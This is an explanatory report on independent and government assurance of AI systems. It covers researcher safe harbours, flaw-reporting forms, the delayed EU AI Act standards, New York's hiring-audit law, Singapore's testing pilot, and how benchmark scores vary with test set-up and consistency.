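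Assurers without clients also need money, and its source can influence what they study. In *Behind the Scenes* (2026), a letter to members, Consumer Reports thanked them for supporting work such as the Instacart investigation. A group that depends on members and donors has a reason to choose subjects that attract attention, and grocery prices attract more attention than errors in a tax office's fraud model. Raji and colleagues point out that academics are biased towards questions that are new enough to publish.

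### Safe harbours

One proposed remedy is a safe harbour for independent researchers, like the one proposed for paid auditors. More than 350 researchers and advocates asked for one in an open letter in March 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The Knight Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* describes two protections. A legal safe harbour would shield good-faith researchers from some liability, and a technical one would stop companies from penalising them, for example by suspending their accounts. Researchers need both because a company could still suspend their accounts partway through a study even if they were safe from lawsuits. In return, they would agree to preserve privacy and prevent harm.

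Companies have adopted parts of the safe harbour proposal. OpenAI widened its existing safe harbour to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, written by the proposal's supporters, says OpenAI did so in response to an early draft.

In January HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard promise that its customers can adopt. Those that do agree to take no legal action over good-faith AI research, grant researchers limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support them if a third party takes legal action against them. The promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If an employer's CV tool uses another company's model, a researcher might need both companies to adopt the promise.

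Legislators have done less. The Federation of American Scientists proposed that Congress create a safe harbour through the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, arguing that few AI companies had kept a 2023 pledge to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a US government report, notes that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to give researchers access to data. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists safe harbours and a legal right to publish critical findings as proposals.

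Researchers' legal protection can also depend on what they study. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing law covers security testing but should explicitly cover problems such as bias and harmful outputs. A researcher who shows that a chatbot leaks passwords may therefore have more protection than one who shows that it gives women worse career advice.

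### Where to send a finding

A researcher with full legal protection may still not know whom to tell about a flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors, argues that many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several, as Johnson explains in *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers*. The paper calls for legal protection, better reporting and a central system for disclosure.

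*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from seven fields to 53. A researcher who finds a phrase that defeats the safeguards on five companies' models may have to find and complete five different forms to warn them all. There is little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so if she stops after one form, the other four companies may never hear of the flaw.

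FLARE-AI is a single form designed to save her that work. She first indicates whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. (If it involves such material, the form refers her to the appropriate authorities, since even possessing the evidence may be illegal.) She then fills in at least six fields and chooses which developers, databases and security agencies should receive the report.

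OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in designing the form, and several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to it. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs, and it cannot oblige a developer to fix anything.

### Testing institutes paid by the state

Government institutes don't depend on fees or donations, and developers give them access that few academics get. In May 2026 CAISI, the testing centre within NIST, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to August 2024.

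By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI tests models before and after release, focusing on abilities that affect national security. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what a model can do without them. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

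Britain's equivalent is the AI Security Institute, which had a budget of about $65 million in 2025, according to Dias. It publishes Inspect, open-source software that automates parts of an evaluation, so researchers with little money can use the same tool as government testers.

State funding brings its own pressures. CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, and it serves as the AI industry's main point of contact in government. Its May announcement included the number of evaluations but not the results, and the public is unlikely to see much from classified tests. CAISI's work is also too narrow to replace other outsiders. Testing a model for national security risks doesn't show whether a CV tool built on it is unfair to jobseekers.

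### Where assurers are scarcest

Poorer countries have few assurers of any kind. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research that found people from developing countries consistently under-represented among those who evaluate AI's social impact. Dias interviewed 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa, and reports shortages of money, skills and computing power. Initial public funding for AI trust and safety was about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, while the American institute received $82 million in 2025.

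One of Dias's interviewees said that the companies carrying out assurance in developing countries are mainly those with international clients, responding to rules elsewhere such as the EU's AI Act. The commercial market may therefore never provide an assurer for a chatbot built only for local users.

Local criteria are missing as well. BBQ, a widely used benchmark for social bias, covers age, disability, gender, nationality, race, religion and several other characteristics, but not caste. A model could do well on every part and still discriminate against people from lower castes in India. Before Indian evaluators could start testing with an adapted version of BBQ, they had to check its question templates by hand, have people confirm that the templates were relevant, translate them into seven languages, verify the translations and develop new metrics.

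Local law can add to the cost. An AI research organisation in Kenya told Dias that strict data protection rules had forced it to use expensive cryptographic methods, when anonymising the data would have protected privacy about as well.

*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) calls on the foundations, development lenders and governments that fund AI projects to make independent evaluation a condition of funding, include its cost in the project's budget, and secure the right to publish by contract before there are any findings to suppress. It also calls for evaluation skills to stay in the regions where the systems operate. This could give local evaluators a steadier income. But a funder wants its projects to look successful, so it might put some of the same pressure on evaluators as a paying client.

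### Whether outside audits are too haphazard

Critics can fairly object that outside audits are unsystematic and can't certify anything. Outsiders study the systems they can reach and already suspect. If they investigated the ten companies with the most complaints and found faults at eight, nobody could conclude that 80 per cent of the industry was at fault, or that the companies they skipped were sound. An employer choosing between two CV tools would get little help if outsiders had examined only one.

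Supporters reply that outsiders complement paid assurers. Raji and colleagues accept that internal audits are valuable and object only to relying on them alone. Each kind of assurer is also better placed to test certain claims. If a pharmacy advertises that its chatbot never recommends a dangerous dose, an outsider with an ordinary account can disprove the claim with one well-documented counterexample. Showing that dangerous answers are rare takes thousands of tests, and a paid assurer with the pharmacy's cooperation is better suited to run them.

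Outsiders can also return later to check whether a company has kept its word. Repeated audits found that Facebook was still discriminating against minority users in job and housing advertisements after it had said it would stop.

This division of labour depends on someone acting on what outsiders find. Raji and colleagues suggest a national system for reporting incidents, which regulators could use to direct auditors to products with repeated complaints. Without such a system, outsiders mostly rely on embarrassing the company, which is more likely to work on a well-known grocery service than on a software vendor the public has never heard of.

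## Can assessment begin before standards are settled?

Assessment can begin before standards are settled, since outsiders have been assessing AI systems for years without an agreed standard. It is harder to say whether a government should make companies rely on these assessments or wait until every assurer uses the same criteria. The European Union built its AI law around standards that committees had not yet written. New York City wrote a formula into its rules and let auditors start. Singapore had testers start first, then used what they learned to write guidance.

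### Europe's unfinished standards

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI for hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI that serves a safety function in products such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements.

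Those requirements are broad, and the EU relies on harmonised standards to turn them into technical detail. The European Commission asks two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these. It then checks whether each finished standard accurately reflects the law, as its *General FAQ* explains. If the standard does, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. This creates a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume a provider that follows the standard meets the corresponding legal requirements. A provider may use another method, but then it has to show for itself that it meets the requirements.

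The standards also affect who does the assessing. Some systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, and *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps which ones. A national authority verifies such a body and then reports it to the Commission and the other member states, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur describes on its page *Notification*.

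| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as identifying people at a distance | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Hiring, education, law enforcement and the other listed uses | The provider |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

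The vendor of the CV-screening tool would therefore assess its own product, even after the standards were finished. The assessment criteria would be better, but applicants would still have no outside assurer.

For biometric systems, a finished set of standards may even reduce outside assessment, because the provider can then choose to assess its own system. Without the standards, the Act requires an outside assessor (a notified body) to judge the system directly against the law, so assessment can begin before standards are settled.

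Jacobs and colleagues criticise how the high-risk rules apply to products. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the law on that product already requires a third-party assessment, and legislators wrote most of those laws to address other hazards. A product with few physical dangers could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules even if its AI behaves unpredictably. The four researchers work for DAkkS, Germany's accreditor, which has an interest in how much outside assessment the law requires, but anyone can check their reading against the legal texts.

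### One standard and a new deadline

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the EU published the final law. The standards bodies missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026.

CEN and CENELEC have now finished one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, which they adopted on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything". It gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal.

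EN 18286, the first standard to arrive, helps providers meet Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which concerns how a provider runs its organisation. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it deals with management and does not give an assurer a threshold for the CV tool's selection ratio of 0.75. The EU has also let all small and medium-sized companies, which make up most European firms, meet this quality management duty in a simplified way.

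Other standards are still drafts. In May 2026 three went out for enquiry, when national standards bodies comment: CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) on cybersecurity, and CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) on logging. The cybersecurity draft reached enquiry about eight months after its due date, and the logging draft more than fifteen months after.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 8 July, legislators adopted the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and biometrics, and delayed the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The preamble attributes the delay to late standards and guidance, but also to member states that were slow to set up the authorities that enforce the Act, so finishing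 the standards on time might not have kept the original date.

The postponement also lets more high-risk systems qualify for the Act's grace period. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of such a system before the rules apply can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, until it significantly changes the design. A CV tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market unassessed, whereas under the original date it would have had to comply. The exemption will mainly benefit vendors who change their products little.

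The EU has been more flexible about general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for them. It instead offers a code of practice that developers can follow now, although the code carries no presumption of conformity. The EU could have used similar provisional criteria for hiring tools, so that assurers could begin assessments while the committees finished the standards.

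### Assessors without work

Few outside assessors appear to be ready, and possibly no authority had designated one under the Act by late 2026. DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced in March that it was the first to gain accreditation for biometric AI under the Act. The Dutch accreditor RvA approved it for systems that identify people at a distance, infer their emotions, or sort them into categories. A national authority still has to designate the company as a notified body before it can do the assessments the Act requires.

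Four months after DEKRA urged manufacturers to get certified before August 2026, the deadline moved to December 2027, which removed much of the urgency. A large testing company can wait for the work to arrive, but a small firm that had hired specialists for the original date might not survive 16 months without the clients it expected.

For medical devices, the bottleneck is designating the assessors. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that designation could start only after further legislation at EU and national level, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the assessors and then have them examine the devices. The association's members would do this work, and they have long argued about their own regulatory burden, but the sequence it describes is hard to avoid because a manufacturer can't finish its assessment until somebody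 has permission to carry it out.

The Omnibus lets bodies that already assess products under other EU laws assess the AI in those products, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for products apply. Manufacturers who wait for the remaining standards may miss it and would then need a body with full designation under the AI Act.

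### New York's formula

New York City started with a calculation, a bias audit of the automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates.

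For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the same ratio as under the four-fifths rule, for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The city set no minimum ratio, so this law allows an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.40 to publish the figure and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor finds the median score in the whole sample, works out what share of each group scored above it, and divides each share by the largest one. The method is quick and any auditor can repeat it, but it can miss what happens to people near the top of the ranking. Suppose a thousand men and a thousand women apply, and the employer interviews the 200 with the highest scores.

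| | Applied | Scored above the median | Interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 500 | 140 |
| Women | 1,000 | 500 | 60 |
| Women's rate divided by men's | | 1.00 | 0.43 |

The published ratio would be a perfect 1.00, even though women were less than half as likely as men to get an interview. An auditor who noticed the gap could tell the employer, but the required calculation would not show it. The formula also omits age and disability. Putting a metric into law early gave auditors a common method but made the metric's faults harder to correct, since the city would have to amend its rules.

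Few employers appear to publish audits. For the main study, *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. The students found 13 notices to candidates and 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. The law applies only where a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the city interpreted this narrowly. An employer whose recruiters weigh a score alongside other factors, without giving it the most weight, can decide that its tool falls outside the law, and doesn't have to announce or explain that decision. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has one that the law doesn't cover, or has ignored its duty. Wright and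 colleagues call this "null compliance".

The compliance rate can't be calculated without knowing how many of the 391 employers used tools covered by the law. Eighteen audits would be an excellent result if 20 employers used them, but if 200 did, more than nine in ten failed to comply.

The state comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, reviewed the city's enforcement in a report published in December 2025. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Few complaints are to be expected, because a rejected candidate may never learn that a tool was involved. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

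New York is therefore a poor test of whether criteria should come first. The city fixed the formula early, but it also let employers decide whether the law covered them and did little to check. Under those conditions, even a much better formula would probably have produced few published audits. The comparison of the 32 companies does show that two sets of reviewers can reach very different results under one law, so written criteria alone may not make assessments consistent.

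### Singapore's pairs

Singapore began by testing AI systems already in use. In February 2025 the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government regulator, and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit it had set up, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. They matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms and published the results that May.

Each pair decided which risks mattered for its application and how to test for them. Methods included sets of test questions, attempts to make the application misbehave, review by human experts, and scoring of answers by other language models. The organisers, who did not issue certificates, wanted to learn how testing works on applications in real use, rather than on the underlying models, and to find practices that others could adopt.

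The first published lesson was to choose tests that suit the application, because a general benchmark may cover risks that don't arise and miss those that do. The pharmacy chatbot from earlier, for example, needs tests about doses far more than tests about writing code. Testers also found that suitable data seldom existed, so the pairs often had to create their own, including rare but important cases.

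Another lesson was to test the application's inner workings as well as its final answers, as Resaro did with the legal research tool. Like the International Network, the organisers advised testers to check the scores that language models give against human judgement.

In May 2025 the Singapore authorities opened a consultation on a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The kit covered made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks, and vulnerability to hostile prompts. In July they turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Singapore took about three months to go from launching the pilot to consulting on draft guidance, whereas Europe took more than three years to go from requesting standards to citing the first one. But Singapore had the easier task, because voluntary guidance doesn't need the legal precision or the agreement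 among countries that a harmonised standard does.

The pilot is weaker evidence of how trustworthy the applications were. The organisations volunteered, and those with the most to hide had little reason to take part. Each pair chose its own tests, so nobody could use the results to rank two hospitals' systems or tell whether one tester was stricter than another. The assessments were careful and helped the seventeen organisations, but they would have been of little use to a buyer comparing their products.

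### Building the criteria during the assessment

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to get the benefits of a common method without waiting for a standards body. Their paper, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), presents a prototype that an assurer could apply to many kinds of AI system. The prototype consists of a responsibility matrix, an interview protocol, a maturity matrix, and a template for the final report.

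The assurer starts by finding out who did what. The responsibility matrix lists six roles (leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities) and shows how involved each should be at every stage of the system's life. The stages run from deciding whether AI is worth using, through data collection, modelling and testing, to monitoring after launch. For the CV tool, the recruiters would be end-users and the applicants the affected community.

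The assurer then interviews people in each role, using questions suited to their responsibilities, and collects evidence such as data, source code and test results. A developer might explain how the vendor chose its training data, and a recruiter might describe what she does when she disagrees with the tool.

The maturity matrix turns this material into grades. It divides each stage into topics and grades each topic as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading, once for the team's process and once for the outcome. One topic is whether the system fits the way an organisation works. The vendor would get "lagging" for process if it had never considered how recruiters screen CVs today, and "lagging" for outcome if the recruiters' old method was better than the tool on every relevant measure. Grading both is useful because a vendor could do well on one and badly on the other.

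Finally, the assurer gives the whole system one of four ratings. The right-hand column below gives hypothetical examples for the CV tool.

| Overall rating | What it means | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assurer did not get enough access to judge | The vendor withheld its selection records |
| 2 | The system falls short of baseline industry expectations | Nobody compared selection rates for men and women |
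| 3 | It meets the baseline, but evidence of best practice is lacking | The vendor compared the rates once, before launch |
| 4 | It meets best practice | The vendor compares them regularly and acts on gaps |

The lowest rating is especially useful because it lets an assurer report that she saw too little, instead of implying that she looked and found nothing wrong. The assurer also uses the report to recommend improvements, based on what the next grade up would require, and can check at a later visit whether the organisation made them.

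The researchers had no agreed standard, so they defined "baseline" and "best practice" themselves from earlier research, existing tools and their own experience of building AI systems. They also defined a third party more loosely than usual, as someone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so a company's internal audit department could qualify.

### Two systems and six experts

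Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had abandoned it before deploying it. They interviewed four employees there. The second was still in testing and helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed seven people there, including three end-users.

The interviews revealed serious problems. Leaders at the private firm had pushed for the tagging tool partly to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was technically feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". In the housing project, an end-user wanted to know how the model would affect people later on, but had no way to get concrete information.

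Applying a selection-rate formula would not have revealed either problem. Both arose from decisions about what to build and whom to ask, which is why Kim and colleagues recommend assessing a project early, before the organisation has spent much on it. Early assessment also lets assessors interview people while they still remember the work. Teams had changed in both projects, and interviewees struggled to answer questions about work done long before.

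The researchers used their assessments and criteria to improve each other, which bears directly on the dispute about whether standards must come first. Interviews about the tagging tool helped them design the maturity matrix. When they applied the matrix to that tool, they found gaps in the interview questions, which they fixed before assessing the housing system. However, because the matrix was partly based on the tagging tool, it was bound to fit that tool, so only the housing system offered anything like a fresh test.

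That test was incomplete. Kim and colleagues did not collect outcome data from either system, such as the model's measured performance, so they have not yet shown that the outcome half of the matrix works. They also did not interview any members of the affected communities. One housing worker doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions at all.

Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance also gave their views after a ten-minute presentation. Most found the framework comprehensive and thought that experienced professionals could use it. But they were predicting this without having used it, and the researchers had recruited them through contacts and referrals. Some expected different assurers to reach different judgements. One found the framework too high-level, and another thought it suited general-purpose AI less well. A lawyer at a car company could not imagine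 any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory and say that a real test of effectiveness would take years. NIST and PwC, which sells assurance, helped fund the work. The study makes a good case that a structured assessment can find important problems before any official standard exists. It can't show whether a second assurer would have given the same grades, or whether either organisation's AI improved as a result.

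### What would settle the order

Each way of ordering standards and assessment has a different drawback. In Europe, companies and assessors lost time, and applicants will go longer without the Act's protection. New York's auditors could start work, but with a calculation that can give a perfect score to a tool that puts few women on the shortlist. In Singapore, buyers have a harder time comparing products. These drawbacks are hard to weigh against one another because nobody has measured how many harmful systems each approach caught or let through.

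This record best supports having governments begin with provisional criteria and revise them on a fixed schedule. Singapore and Carnegie Mellon both show that people can write usable criteria after a few assessments, and both learned things from real systems that a committee might have missed. But this approach suits guidance better than law. A company facing a fine needs to know in advance what it has to do, and a threshold that changes every few months would be unfair and expensive. Legislators could first require an outside assessment and publication of the method, then add binding thresholds once different assurers can apply them consistently.

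A controlled trial would give better evidence. Researchers could plant faults in several versions of a CV-screening tool. A draft standard would cover some of these faults, such as a low selection ratio for women, but not others, such as marking down applicants who had been ill. Half of the assurers would use the draft standard, and the other half would design their own assessments. The researchers could then count how many of the planted faults each group found.

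They should also measure how often assurers in the same group agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because people sometimes agree by chance. If assurers used four ratings equally often and at random, two of them would match 25 per cent of the time. Suppose they actually matched 70 per cent of the time. The usual correction divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

(0.70 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.60

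Assurers would then have achieved 60 per cent of the possible agreement beyond chance. If those using the draft standard agreed more and found at least as many faults of both kinds, the case for settling standards first would be much stronger. If they agreed more but missed faults that the standard left out and that assurers working without it found, it would be better to assess first and write the standard afterwards.

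A trial like this can't measure the harm done while a government waits. Someone would have to follow real systems over time and record complaints, errors and repairs under each approach. Europe could start with biometric systems, where notified bodies may have to assess some products before the standards are complete and others afterwards. If regulators kept the assessment files from both groups and recorded which systems later failed, they could see whether the standards had improved the assessors' judgement.

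## Do tests and metrics support the conclusions drawn from them?

Tests of AI systems usually support narrow conclusions better than broad ones. Keller and colleagues give the example of using a maths benchmark to claim that a model can reason. People can make the same mistake with GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of school maths, but they want more clarity when people use it as evidence of logical reasoning, which is a wider skill. Even the maths score needs careful interpretation, because models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, and their training data probably included some of the originals.

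### What 445 benchmarks measured

Bean and colleagues also examined benchmarks in general. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 papers that each introduced a language-model benchmark at one of six leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024. They recorded how each paper defined the property it measured, chose its questions, scored the answers and justified its claims.

| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of benchmarks |
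|---|---|
| Defined the property they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures that property | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Chose at least some questions by random sampling | 17.1% |
| Reported uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The reviewers judged nearly half of the definitions counted in the first figure to be contested, as often happens with properties such as "harmlessness". Only about 41 per cent of all the benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition.

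Many authors also used whatever questions were easy to get (convenience sampling). The share is 27 or 39 per cent, depending on which of the paper's two wordings is used. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a maths exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on those questions does not predict how it will handle larger numbers.

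The lack of statistics matters most when someone uses a benchmark to choose between models. Suppose one model gets 85 per cent of 200 questions right and another gets 81 per cent. If their answers are independent, the four-point gap is only about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it. Five in six of the benchmark papers did not warn readers that a gap like this could be due to chance.

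These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers and achieved about 52 per cent of the possible agreement beyond chance, slightly less than the hypothetical assurers in the last example. They probably agreed more often on whether a paper reported an error margin than on whether its definition was contested. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review and everything published after 2024.

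*Measuring what Matters* is good evidence that many benchmark authors never explain why their benchmarks measure the right thing. It is weaker evidence that the benchmarks are wrong, because a benchmark can measure the right thing without that explanation. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tests benchmarks more directly, applying two checks adapted from psychology to 56 of them. Convergent validity requires that if two benchmarks both measure reasoning, models that do well on one also do well on the other. Discriminant validity requires scores for different properties to vary at least partly independently. If "reasoning" scores rise and fall exactly with general knowledge scores, nobody can tell from them which of the two the benchmark measures.

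### What the 38 per cent counted

The British government says that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools have harmful metrics. That figure comes from *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a review for the World Privacy Forum, an American research group. According to VentureBeat, the review covered 18 tools that governments and multilateral organisations used, so 38 per cent is about seven tools.

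Kaye and Dixon counted tools that included "faulty fixes", their term for problematic or ineffective ways of measuring AI systems, especially their fairness and explainability. Some tools lacked the quality checks that are normal for software. Others used a measure outside the setting it was meant for. An assurer would make this second mistake by using the four-fifths rule from hiring to judge whether a cancer test was fair. Equal rates of positive results would be a poor target if one group had more cancer.

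Kaye and Dixon studied only 18 tools. Even if they had picked them at random from a large market, the true share of tools that include a faulty method could plausibly lie anywhere between about 20 and 61 per cent. The tools were also ones in government use, which may be better or worse than the ones companies buy. And the count treats a tool with one faulty measure among twenty the same as one whose measures are all faulty.

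The review is more useful as a list of faults to look for. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reported that some organisations used tools that did not suit their AI or had not been properly vetted, and that many tools lacked documentation. Dixon told the association that faulty measures lead to "very poor corrections". For example, a vendor that adjusts a CV tool to improve a faulty fairness score may leave the discrimination in place or add to it.

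Microsoft, IBM and Google developed some of the methods and also build many of the systems that people measure with them. This is a good reason for assurers to check the methods on data where they already know the answer, though it does not make the methods wrong.

### Many tools for scoring and few for finding harm

A good metric does little to help an assurer who has not worked out what to measure. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 390 audit tools between August 2022 and September 2023 and interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations. They found many tools for evaluating systems and managing standards, but far fewer for discovering harms, communicating results or pressing for change. Only 45 tools, about 12 per cent, helped auditors find harms or choose what to audit. These included incident databases, hotlines and guides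 for communities.

An auditor of the CV tool would therefore find it much easier to get software that computes selection rates than software that collects complaints from people who had been ill. If she starts with the software she has, she will tend to look for the faults it can measure.

Practitioners often adapted tools or built their own. Ojewale and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 152 practitioners in which 62 per cent used existing tools, but only 7 per cent followed a standardised framework for the whole audit. Two auditors may therefore run the same fairness software on different groups and records and report figures that are not comparable.

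The count also has limits. The researchers searched in English, found most interviewees through their own contacts, and spoke only to people in North America and Europe. And a few good tools for finding harm might be enough.

Both reviews describe the tools of 2023. Since then, the British government's testers have released Inspect, Singapore has drafted its starter kit, and researchers have built the FLARE-AI form for reporting flaws, which addresses one of the gaps Ojewale and colleagues identified. NIST and the International Network have also published guidance on measurement. These releases improve what assurers can use, but they don't show how many assurers use them or whether the share of faulty measures has fallen. The British government's 2025 roadmap repeated a figure that was already two years old.

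### One model with two scores

A sound benchmark can still give very different results depending on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent, according to the results list of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. The same model scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up, according to an ARC Prize figure that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

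ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about an earlier version of the model, describes the two set-ups. The standard one gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward as it plays. The adapted one uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

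| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

One model has twelve scores, from 17.5 to 99.9 per cent. Effort made a large difference on the standard set-up but hardly any on the adapted one. A vendor could truthfully quote the best score without naming the set-up, but a customer who ran the model differently could get a much worse result.

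The set-up can even change which model comes first, so two companies could each advertise a win on the same benchmark. With the standard set-up, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3. In ARC Prize's results list, Astra leads with 100 per cent and Fable has 97.7.

OpenAI had objected to the standard set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which was about its GPT-5.6 Sol model. The company argued that benchmarks always measure the technical set-up along with the model, The Decoder reported, and ARC Prize answered that a shared set-up keeps comparisons fair. Both are right, because a researcher comparing models needs the same conditions for each, while a customer who will use OpenAI's features wants to know what the model can do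 with them. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, which seems the best solution.

Inferring general intelligence from either score is a bigger step. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for declaring the era of artificial general intelligence based on the 99.9 per cent score. ARC Prize itself says that a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much ordinary work lacks.

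### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks report how often a model answers correctly on a single try. A business that uses the model every day also needs to know whether it will still be right when a question is repeated or a customer words it differently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models for this consistency, using questions that are easy for most people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

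The 544 questions form 136 groups of four. The questions in a group test the same skill with different names, details or pictures. Each model answered every question six times. From the results, the researchers estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 out of 16.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
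| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored 96 to 98 per cent on single tries but averaged 86 per cent on the stricter measure, consistency. Claude Opus 5.5, in twelfth place, was less than seven points behind the leader on single tries but 29 points behind on consistency. A buyer who saw only the single-try scores might think the two models were nearly equal.

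An assurer can learn from the pattern of a model's mistakes. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8 per cent chance of getting each answer right, it would get 16 in a row right only about 70 per cent of the time. It did so much more often because its mistakes fell repeatedly on the same few questions. Engineers can find and study those questions, but they need to test more than one wording. Among the top 12 models, in most groups where a model made any mistake, all its mistakes were on just one of the four questions. A tester who picked one question at random from such a group would have a 75 per cent chance of picking one that the model always got right.

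About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. A pharmacy that wants a model to count tablets in a photograph should therefore worry more than one that wants it to sort a list of names, but neither could learn this from the overall score.

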